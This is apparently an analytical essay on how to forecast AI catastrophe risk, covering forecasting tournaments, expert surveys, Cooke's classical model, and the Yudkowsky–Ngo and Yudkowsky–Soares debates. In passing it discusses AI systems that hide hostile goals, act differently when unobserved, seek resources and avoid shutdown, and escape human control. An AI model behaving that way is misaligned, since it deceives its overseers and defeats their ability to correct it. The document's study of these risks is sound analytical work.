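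Suppose there are 1,000 AI companies, of which 200 are reckless and 800 careful. A safety inspection halves a company's chance of a serious accident, from 40% to 20% if it is reckless and from 5% to 2.5% if it is careful. The regulator knows roughly which companies are reckless and inspects 180 of them, along with 80 of the careful ones.

| Invented example | Companies | Expected accidents | Accident rate |
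|---|---|---|---|
| Companies the regulator inspects | 260 | 36 + 2 = 38 | 14.6% |
| Companies it doesn't inspect | 740 | 8 + 36 = 44 | 5.9% |
| All companies, if it inspected every one | 1,000 | 40 + 20 = 60 | 6% |
| All companies, if it inspected none | 1,000 | 80 + 40 = 120 | 12% |

The first two rows give the conditional forecasts. They are correct, and anyone who bet on them would do well, but they make inspections appear to more than double the danger. The last two rows give the causal forecasts, which show that inspecting everyone would halve the number of accidents. A forecaster could have an excellent record on the conditional question and still give the regulator terrible advice.

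In statistics, the two aims also call for different methods. Leo Breiman, in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), contrasted statisticians who assume a model of how nature produces the data with those who treat the mechanism as a black box and look for whatever predicts new data best. He thought his profession relied far too heavily on the first approach, partly because very different models can fit equally well. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five predictors from 30. Several may do almost equally well, and each implies that different factors matter.

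Galit Shmueli, in *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010), showed why the best explanation may not give the best predictions. The expected squared error of a prediction is the sum of three terms:

expected error = irreducible noise + bias² + variance.

Bias is the amount by which a model misses the true relationship on average, and variance is how much its predictions would change if the researcher had drawn a different sample. A researcher who wants an explanation tries to remove the bias, while one who wants predictions tries to minimise the total error from bias and variance. A simple model that leaves out real causes may predict better, because estimating every cause from a small, noisy sample can add more error through variance than it removes through bias.

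A correct theory of AI could therefore score worse than a trend line in a forecasting tournament, and this would be only weak evidence against the theory. But Shmueli's result is about new data from the same process. The trend line has no such advantage if the process changes, as it does for Bankman's investors.

Karger and colleagues accept that forecasting tournaments need to change if they are to help prevent a catastrophe. They want the next tournaments to reward people for finding early warning signs and writing explanations that help officials tell those signs from distractions. Such explanations would be more useful to a regulator than an unexplained forecast of 3%, though judging them is harder than computing a Brier score.

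### When the argument may be wrong

An argument can state a very precise risk and still contain a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010) proposed a way to allow for this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument about it is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

Most people who quote an argument's conclusion give only P(X|A), the risk if the argument is sound. The table applies the whole formula to two invented arguments.

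| | Argument that the risk is tiny | Argument that the risk is high |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if the argument is sound | 10⁻⁹ | 90% |
| Chance that it is sound | 99.9% | 20% |
| Risk if it is flawed | 10⁻³ | 1% |
| Contribution if sound | about 10⁻⁹ | 18% |
| Contribution if flawed | 10⁻⁶ | 0.8% |
| **Overall risk** | **about 10⁻⁶** | **18.8%** |

In the first case the overall risk is 1,000 times the argument's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so refining the 10⁻⁹ would be a waste of effort. A second argument with the same chance of a flaw would help much more. If its flaws were independent of the first argument's, and the risk were still 10⁻³ when both failed, the overall risk would fall to about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

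Flaws of this kind do occur in careful work. One example from Ord and colleagues is an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the reaction. It contributed a great deal, and the explosion was more than twice as powerful as they expected.

In the second case, a person who thinks the argument is probably wrong still ends up with a risk of almost 19%. Finding a flaw in an argument for catastrophe doesn't show that the catastrophe won't happen, and a 20% chance that the argument is sound is enough to make the risk serious. The result depends mostly on that probability. If it were 5%, the overall risk would be about 5.5%, and if it were 50%, the risk would be 45.5%.

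The formula also works backwards. Someone who puts the overall risk at 3%, and who accepts the 90% and the 1%, must think there is only about a 2% chance that the argument is sound. Their disagreement with someone at 19% is then about whether that chance is 2% or 20%, which the two can discuss. But using the forecasters' 3% in place of the 1%, as the risk if the argument is flawed, would be a mistake. Their figure presumably already includes some chance that the argument is right, so the formula would count that chance twice.

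The formula gives no method for choosing these numbers. The risk of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is especially hard to estimate, because it has to cover every way the catastrophe might happen for reasons outside the argument.

### Judging an explanation that has no record

One way to judge whether an argument is sound is to look for evidence for each step separately. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by five or six degrees. He had no record of anyone forecasting such a thing, but physicists had already measured in the laboratory how gases absorb heat, and it was well known that burning coal produces carbon dioxide. His figure was too high by modern estimates, but he was right about the direction and roughly right about the size.

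Separate support for each step matters because uncertainty builds up along a chain of reasoning. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true is only 33%. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has set out the case for AI catastrophe as separate premises, which lets a critic dispute one without rejecting the whole argument.

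The physicist David Deutsch offers a different test in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He thinks a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that nobody can change its details without spoiling its account of the facts. In the Greek myth, winter comes because Demeter grieves each year while her daughter Persephone is in the underworld. A storyteller could replace the grief with anger, or Demeter with another god, and explain winter just as well. But if the tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons, Australia must have summer while Europe has winter, and no adjustment to the theory could explain the opposite.

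Yudkowsky's stages look rather easy to vary. If an AI system threatens someone, it is at an early stage, and if it behaves well, it may be at a later one and hiding its goals. To make the account harder to vary, its supporters could say beforehand which observations would separate a hidden hostile goal from a harmless one, such as a difference in behaviour when the system has good reason to think nobody is watching. Supporters of the rival view, that AI systems have broadly human motives, need to do the same, because people lie, cheat and threaten each other, so almost any bad behaviour by an AI system will have a human precedent.

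Advance prediction is the most familiar test, and philosophers have argued about it since the nineteenth century. William Whewell thought a theory gains special support when it predicts facts that nobody used in constructing it. John Stuart Mill disagreed, arguing that a fact supports a theory equally well whether people learned it before or after devising the theory.

Patrick Maher (1988) used a coin example to defend the value of prediction. One person watches 99 tosses, records the results, and then predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another person correctly predicts all 99 results before the tosses and also predicts that the next will be heads. Both now have the same list and make the same forecast, but almost anyone would trust the second person far more. The chance of guessing all 99 tosses correctly is less than 1 in 10²⁹, so that person must have some way of knowing the results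 in advance.

Some good examples also support Mill. Astronomers had known for over 50 years that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows, and in 1915 Einstein's general relativity accounted for the difference. Einstein had no adjustable number he could set to get the right answer, so physicists rightly treated this old fact as strong evidence for the theory.

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober (2004) offer a way to reconcile these cases. Someone who already knows the data may fit a theory to its accidents as well as its real patterns, which statisticians call overfitting. A successful prediction makes this less likely. When other evidence shows that nobody overfitted, as with Mercury, it matters much less whether the theory came before the data. This seems the best view of the dispute. It implies that informal arguments about AI need advance predictions more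 than a theory with exact equations does, because their terms are loose enough that supporters can fit them to events without noticing.

### Ngo's request for predictions

In 2021 LessWrong published a discussion between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI. Yudkowsky believed he understood something deep about how capable agents pursue goals, and that it explained why people would find such agents hard to correct. Ngo replied that theories this deep have usually earned trust by making surprising predictions that came true, and he asked which such predictions Yudkowsky's theory had made.

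Yudkowsky compared his position to thermodynamics. An inventor can keep adding wheels to a perpetual motion machine until nobody can find the fault in the design, but a person who understands conservation of energy knows it won't run. On this view, a deep theory mostly rules things out, and can do so without predicting what the inventor will build next. Yudkowsky also suspected that Ngo was too reluctant to trust reasoning that lacked conventional approval.

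The comparison explains how such knowledge could work, but it doesn't show that Yudkowsky has it. Physicists trust thermodynamics because they have measured many engines and chemical reactions, and every perpetual motion machine has failed. Ngo was asking for the equivalent of those measurements.

Yudkowsky's own earlier standard supports the request. In *Blind Empiricism* he says he wanted to see the code for AI experiments before hearing the results, to test whether he could predict them. He argues that if researchers can't foresee an experiment's dangers before running it, then at some level of capability the experiment will kill them. He also wants supporters of a theory to put their predictions on record so that neither side can change the test afterwards.

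It doesn't follow that he has to give a date. The Epistemologist is right that a person can reasonably expect a collapse without knowing the year, but he could still predict that Bankman's accounts would show few real investments and that withdrawals would become a problem as soon as deposits slowed. Similar predictions about AI systems would be the natural reply to Barnett and colleagues, who accuse Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares of explaining everything after the event.

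### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares gave a different defence in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that some end states are easier to predict than the path to them. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes two of their examples. A lottery player will almost certainly lose, although nobody knows which numbers the player will choose or which will come up, and an ice cube in hot water will melt, although nobody can follow each molecule. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book treats it as similarly easy to predict that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, with consequences that threaten humanity's survival.

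It is possible to know that something will happen without knowing when. Nobody can predict whether a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay in the next second or in three minutes, but the chance that it lasts an hour is about 1 in 10¹⁸. Arrhenius was right that burning coal would warm the planet, though he thought it would take thousands of years to make much difference at the rate coal was burned in his day.

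In each case, there is a known reason why almost every possibility has the same outcome. A ticket in the British lottery is one of about 45 million combinations, all equally likely to win the jackpot. Far more arrangements of the molecules are melted than frozen, and physicists can count them. To make the same argument about AI, someone would have to show that most of the goals an AI system might acquire are fatal to people, and that training selects among them more or less at random. Barnett and colleagues deny the second claim. Evolution shaped human motives only indirectly, through genes, whereas training adjusts every connection in an AI system directly, so they expect its results to be much closer to what the trainers wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares think that training on behaviour does little to determine the motives behind it.

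Chess offers a closer comparison, and Yudkowsky used it years before the book. Someone watching the world champion Garry Kasparov play a weak opponent can't predict his moves but can predict that he will win. *Belief in Intelligence* gives the reason: the observer knows Kasparov's goal and believes he is skilled enough to reach it. But Yudkowsky and Soares write that the preferences of a mature AI are practically impossible to predict, so they can't assume knowledge of its goal. They have to rely instead on Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many agents, though not all, are likely to seek resources and avoid shutdown. Chess also has two sides and a fixed definition of winning, while people and several AI systems might trade, form alliances or want compatible things.

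A sound easy call about an outcome usually predicts something about the path to it as well. As an ice cube melts, it gets smaller and the water cools. A climate scientist who expects a much hotter world in 2100 will also have a range for 2060, even without knowing the weather on any given day. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AI is different, because people may learn little from a system too weak to defeat them about one that can, and they will get only one try with the stronger system. Barnett and colleagues answer that there are many degrees of power between the two. Microsoft, for example, is already too powerful for anyone to switch off like a tool, but it can't take over the world. If AI systems spend years in that range, people will have chances to notice and correct problems, and the forecast of the outcome will depend on how well they use those chances.

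Reviewers disagree about how much of the book's claim is an easy call. *Book Review If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepts the claim after adding "probably" before "dies", and reads it as limited to something like present conditions and techniques. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* counts three premises that the book defends at length and two more that it hardly defends. A third review, Kraus (2025), is titled *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. A conclusion that needs this many disputed premises is a hard call, even if some of them, such as the physical possibility of machines much more capable than people, are easy ones. Yudkowsky himself wrote in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* that some propositions about the future seemed forced to him, but that these should be relatively rare.

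People have wrongly predicted outcomes that seemed inevitable. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, mentions Thomas Malthus's prediction of a population disaster and Yudkowsky's own claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. He adds that someone with a history of false alarms can still be right. Malthus reasoned that population doubles at regular intervals while food supply grows by only a fixed amount each time, so hunger must eventually limit the population. His arithmetic was correct, but farmers learned to grow food much faster than he had assumed, and many families chose to have fewer children.

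## Forecasting tournaments

It took decades of rising harvests to be sure that Malthus was wrong. A forecasting tournament can test people sooner, because the same person can answer questions about next year and about the end of the century. The 2022 tournament mentioned in earlier sections is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the largest on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022.

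### Who took part and what they forecast

The institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Some of the experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or climate, and others on existential risk in general. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups to shared estimates. The groups' estimates continued to differ on most risks.

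The tournament had four stages. In the first, participants forecast alone. In the second, they joined a team of only superforecasters or only experts, and in the third, a mixed team. In the fourth, each mixed team read another team's summary of its reasoning. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout.

The institute paid for accuracy on questions that would resolve within a few years. For questions with later dates, it used reciprocal scoring and offered bonuses to participants who predicted other forecasters' answers well and wrote persuasive rationales. A **rationale** consists of the facts, reasons and models that a forecaster gives for a probability.

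The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

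The gap between experts and superforecasters was widest on AI in percentage points, but it was not unusually large as a ratio. The experts' figure was about eight times the superforecasters' for extinction by AI and about seven times for extinction by nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons. Some of the disagreement about AI probably comes from differing general attitudes to catastrophes, which no argument about AI would change.

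Recruitment may also explain part of the gap, because experts willing to spend months forecasting existential risks may already take them more seriously than their colleagues do. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about AI. About half of the experts (51%) dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

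The wording of a question can matter even more. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An institute employee expected a much smaller effect on the tournament's participants, since most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still be larger than the gap between the experts and the superforecasters.

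### The first 38 answers

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025, covering AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. AI systems scored much higher than participants expected on three standard tests: MATH (problems from school mathematics competitions), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). In July 2025 they also reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students.

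| Probability given to a result at least this good | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

If forecasters' ranges are well calibrated, the true result lands in the upper half as often as in the lower half, so the average in the last row should be close to 50% over many questions. Both groups' averages were well below that, and the superforecasters' average was much further below.

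The odds method from the section on track records measures how strongly the four results favour the experts, who gave each result between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the questions were independent, multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four questions depended on how fast the same kind of AI system improved. If they amount to a single observation, the odds are between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

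Forecasters in the same tournament made the opposite error on climate technology, where they overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

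On both AI and climate, the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did, which made their forecasts less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate. Over all the questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from luck. The superforecasters and experts were both much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants.

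Neither individual superforecasters nor individual experts beat two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and the simple rules are hard to beat on such questions. A different mix of questions would have given a different result. "No change" is a terrible forecast for a test on which AI systems are improving quickly, so that rule must have made up for those errors on other questions.

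Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one at the 84th percentile. The medians may have been slightly more accurate than a forecast of no change, though the evidence is weak, and they did not beat trend extrapolation. A median can't remove an error that most participants share, and most participants' forecasts on AI were too low.

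### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about 2100

The institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of risk by 2100. For every long-run risk, the correlation between accuracy and estimated risk was close to zero and not statistically significant.

This rules out a strong, simple pattern, so the tournament does not show that the best forecasters dismiss the risk from AI or that they fear it. A weaker relationship could still exist, because with 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction (twice 1/√169). The range is wider if some people skipped questions.

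Luck in the scores also makes real relationships harder to detect. An observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the scores' reliability, which is the share of their variation that reflects lasting skill. Suppose the reliability of scores on these 38 questions is 0.25, an invented but not outlandish figure. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and belief would then appear as 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15, which could easily go undetected in the tournament.

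The kind of question matters as much as the number of questions. An overall score combines questions on hydrogen prices with questions on AI tests, and skill at forecasting hydrogen prices may be no guide to skill at judging AI risk. The participants most and least worried about AI gave surprisingly similar answers on 45 shorter-run indicators. Two groups that make the same short-run forecasts will get the same scores whatever happens, so the outcomes of those questions can't show which group is right about 2100.

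The organisers suspect that the people most worried about AI allowed themselves more extreme forecasts at distances where no embarrassing result could reach them. But the same pattern would appear if their argument were correct and simply had few consequences before AI systems became much more capable. Karger and colleagues had warned in March 2022, before the tournament began, that good short-run stand-ins for long-run outcomes are elusive. A survey of forecasts for 2025 by the group AI Digest came closer to the disputed claims. About half of its questions concerned tests of skills used in AI research, and the rest covered effects such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and people losing control of AI systems, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

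The tournament's next set of questions resolves in 2030, and the two groups gave different forecasts on some of them. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%. If he has, the odds shift towards the experts by a factor of nine, but if he hasn't, they shift towards the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09 (0.99 ÷ 0.91). The question depends on one philosopher's opinion, but the superforecasters would still find a "yes" hard to explain away.

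Other questions cover how many people in rich countries are in the labour force and how much of the American economy consists of software and information services. They test whether AI is changing the economy, which exam scores can't show. Questions about hydrogen costs and carbon capture will test forecasters' optimism about climate technology for a second time. The Forecasting Research Institute also wants to know whether the people who were accurate up to 2025 stay accurate over five to eight years, and whether the most accurate forecasters over that longer period hold different views about extinction. The forecasts of catastrophe will remain almost untested. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by AI before 2030 was one in a million, and humanity's survival until then would barely distinguish that forecast from one of 1%, which is ten thousand times higher.

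### AI questions compared with other questions

Good forecasters have an impressive record on subjects other than AI. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes research by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reports that superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 on ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of questions on many subjects.

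Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, which is easy to beat because most forecasting questions resolve "no". On the main feed of Metaculus, 70% do, so someone who knew nothing about the subjects and answered 30% to every question would score 0.21. The superforecasters' score of 0.081 is also far better than 0.21.

Treating each of the tournament's four AI results as an event that happened puts them on the same scale, and gives the superforecasters an average penalty of 0.82 and the experts 0.58. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets the threshold for each event after the result is known, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.33 on such questions. Both groups still did much worse than that.

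Comparisons of accuracy between topics on a public platform are harder to interpret. Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond* notes that there is no standard way to compare track records and recommends that platforms commit to a method in advance. The main obstacle is that some questions are harder to predict than others. Even a forecaster who knows every probability exactly has an expected Brier score (lower is better) of 0.09 on events with a 10% chance and 0.25 on events with a 50% chance. Metaculus found that its AI forecasts were less accurate than its forecasts overall. This may be because its users understood AI less well, or because the AI questions had probabilities closer to 50%.

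Errors that all go in the same direction are more informative, because difficulty alone would produce errors in both. The institute now runs a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public who forecast AI progress. Most expected AI systems to reach an 80% success rate by the end of 2026 on software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. According to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), systems reached that level in April, and superforecasters and the public underestimated progress more than AI experts did. Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

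*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where methods that work elsewhere seem to fail. In the summer of 2026, top human forecasters, and the AI systems that now match them on general questions, gave a 5% chance that AI would that year solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous mathematical problems with a prize of $1 million each. OpenAI claimed a solution to one in September, though mathematicians may take years to confirm it.

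Forecasters have underestimated some aspects of AI, but most expected it to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that they were right.

### Why forecasters were too low on AI

One common explanation is that forecasters expect the world to stay as it is. Zucker, in *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"*, argues that experts who lack a relevant historical comparison too often assume that nothing will happen until the evidence is overwhelming. Forecasting platforms may teach this habit, since "no" is usually the right answer to their questions. But the climate questions count against this as a general explanation, because the same participants predicted large changes on them. They would have been right to assume that hydrogen would stay expensive and that there would be almost no carbon capture. Superforecasters may still expect less change than experts do,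 but that can't explain why the experts' AI forecasts were also too low.

The AI experts forecast all four AI results more accurately than the superforecasters did, perhaps because the superforecasters knew too little about AI. But the climate experts' forecasts for hydrogen and carbon capture were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Experts may expect more progress in their own fields than other people do, which would make their forecasts more accurate only when progress is fast. The AI results alone therefore don't show that experts understand what drives progress.

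Todd, who made the same mistake, suggests two ways in which people misread trends. The first is to assume that progress is linear when it is exponential. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, someone who expects it to gain two points every year will forecast 10% three years later, while someone who expects it to keep doubling will forecast 32%. This could easily produce errors as large as those on the AI tests. But the people who forecast 0.32 or 0.60 million tonnes of carbon capture were willing to predict steep growth from a tiny base, so if they did assume linear progress in AI, they did not assume it for every subject.

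He also suggests that forecasters saw AI progress speed up in 2024, doubted that the faster trend would last, and so guessed a rate between the old and new ones. This may well explain forecasts from 2025, but it can't explain the tournament's errors, because participants finished forecasting in October 2022, before progress sped up. It also doesn't fit the climate questions, where more doubt about rapid progress would have made forecasts more accurate.

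Forecasters may instead have reasoned well from wrong inputs. AI progresses partly because developers spend more on training larger systems. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares participants' forecasts of growth in this spending with estimates from the research group Epoch AI. The superforecasters expected annual growth of 6.4% to 11% and the experts expected 5.7% to 19.5%, while Epoch AI's range was 34% to 91.4%. Over eight years, spending would multiply by 2.3 at 11% annual growth, by 10 at 34% and by 180 at 91.4%. A forecaster who expected 11% growth would naturally expect slower AI progress than one who expected 34% or more.

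This explanation is the most likely to pass the climate test, because people can overestimate investment in one industry while underestimating it in another. That would explain errors in opposite directions, which a fixed bias towards or against change can't. The United States passed large subsidies for clean hydrogen and carbon capture in August 2022, in the middle of the tournament, and participants may have expected the money to produce working plants sooner than it did, though this is conjecture.

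Alexander reports that some experts don't think there is a problem to explain. The climate results support this view, because forecasters with no general bias should be too low in some fields and too high in others. Whether bad luck is a plausible explanation for the AI forecasts depends on how closely the four AI results are linked. If the results were independent, a calibrated forecaster would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of an average as low as the superforecasters' 9.7%, and a 1 in 25 chance of one as low as the experts' 24.6%. If the results were perfectly correlated, the chances would be about 1 in 10 and 1 in 4, and bad luck would be an adequate explanation.

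Bad luck is a less convincing explanation for the later errors. The panel made new forecasts in 2025, when its members could see that earlier ones had been too low, and on several measures the new ones were also too low. Some caution is still reasonable, because the later questions are also linked to each other, and people who collect forecasting failures tend to pick the striking ones. On balance, forecasters seem to have systematically underestimated what AI systems can do and how much revenue they generate. The evidence doesn't show a similar error about AI's effects on the wider economy.

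After the tournament, the superforecasters' median forecast was a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound change. Assuming AGI does arrive by then, they put the risk of extinction by AI more than four times higher. Four times 0.38% is about 1.5%, half of the experts' 3%. Faster progress would therefore close part of the gap between the groups, but the rest comes from different views about what AGI would do, and none of the 38 resolved questions tested those views.

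## Expert surveys and structured elicitation

A tournament takes months of work, and many participants drop out. A survey takes less effort from each person and can reach far more people, so most of the AI risk figures in the news come from surveys. Those figures vary widely. In two studies published in 2026, experts estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. The typical answer was 0.3% in one study, and above 10% for each of 18 separate risks in the other.

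### From many opinions to one number

**Elicitation** is a set procedure for getting probabilities from experts and combining them. Organisers choose the experts, word the questions and decide how to combine the answers, and any of these choices can make the result several times higher or lower.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much survey results can depend on who is asked. At an event at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. They had slightly changed the question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median answer was 5%. The audience's median was between 40% and 60%. People who go to an event about AI risk presumably worry about it more than most researchers do, although the change to the question and the gap of more than two years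 between the surveys may also explain some of the difference.

The method of combining experts' answers can matter almost as much. Suppose five experts answer 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The mean is 12.3%, the median is 1%, and averaging the logarithms of the odds gives 2.2%. A newspaper could report any of these as what experts think. The mean depends heavily on the person who said 50%, but the median would be the same if that person had said 2%.

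### Cooke's classical model

All three methods treat the experts as equally reliable. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model, which weights experts by their performance, and set it out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991).

The experts first answer **seed questions**, to which the organisers already know the answer or soon will. For each question, each expert gives three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bands. If the expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true answers will fall in the lowest band, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest.

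The organisers then compare the observed shares *s* with these expected shares *p* by calculating *D* = Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*), which is zero for a perfect match. If the expert is well calibrated, 2*ND* over *N* questions approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

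An expert could get a good calibration score by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also scores how informative the ranges are. For each question, this information score is Σ *p* ln(*p*/*r*), where *r* is the share of the plausible range that each band covers. Narrower ranges score higher. An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the average information score, and organisers often give no weight to anyone whose calibration score falls below a cutoff.

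| Invented example with 20 seed questions | Ruth | Karl | Mei |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers in each band | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Calibration score | 1 | 0.62 | 0.00014 |
| Share of the plausible range between the 5% and 95% values | 50% | 10% | 2% |
| Information score | 0.37 | 1.76 | 3.20 |
| Final weight | 25% | 75% | 0.03% |
| Probability given to the event of interest | 10% | 4% | 40% |

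Karl gets three times Ruth's weight because his ranges are much narrower and his calibration is still respectable. Mei's ranges are the narrowest, but half of the true answers fell outside them, so her forecast gets almost no weight. The plain average of the three forecasts is 18%, and the weighted average is 5.5%.

Scientists have used the model to judge the danger from a volcano on Montserrat and to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For each of 33 studies that used the model, Abigail Colson and Cooke (2017) set the weights using most of the seed questions and scored the combined answers on the rest. Weighting by performance scored better than equal weighting in 26 of the studies.

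Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe that weights experts in this way. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, included calibration questions in a survey at three AI conferences in 2018, but the survey was about when AI would be able to do people's jobs.

The method would be hard to apply to a catastrophe. An outcome with a probability of 0.3% lies far beyond an expert's 95% value, where 20 seed questions hardly test the expert's accuracy. Organisers would also need seed questions similar enough to the catastrophe that skill at answering them would apply to it, which was already a problem for the tournament. The model looks more promising for intermediate quantities, such as how often a particular safeguard fails.

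### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a standing panel whose members the Forecasting Research Institute will eventually be able to score. The panel, known as LEAP, began monthly surveys in June 2025 and is due to run through 2028. It has more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and AI industry employees, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Panelists explain their forecasts in writing, and they wrote 1.7 million words in the first three surveys.

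An expert's profession made little difference. The institute made 408 comparisons between kinds of expert and found 32 statistically significant differences, when chance alone would produce about 20. For instance, economists were not noticeably more sceptical about AI than computer scientists.

On the few panel questions that have resolved so far, most panelists expected too little progress in AI's software skills and too little revenue for AI companies, as the previous section described. But the panelists disagreed widely. On a difficult test of competitive programming, the median forecasts were low, yet a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI systems to score at least 60% by 2030. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute says it wants to find out who was most accurate on such questions and what those people believe about other topics.

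Mathematics may provide an early test. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports that a quarter of the panel's experts gave a chance of at least 81% that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. If mathematicians confirm the solution that OpenAI claimed in September 2026, the odds favouring the first group's forecasts over the second's will rise by a factor of at least 2.7 (81 ÷ 30).

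Some results will depend on the exact wording of the questions. The panel's experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after that survey closed in June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models made by Anthropic. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models, and the question covered only initial releases.

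The same survey covered catastrophic risk. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe much as the 2022 tournament did, as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute gives the experts' overall estimates in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which introduces a similar set of forecasts made by AI systems.

| Median expert's probability of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
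|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow up to 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If AI progress is rapid up to 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

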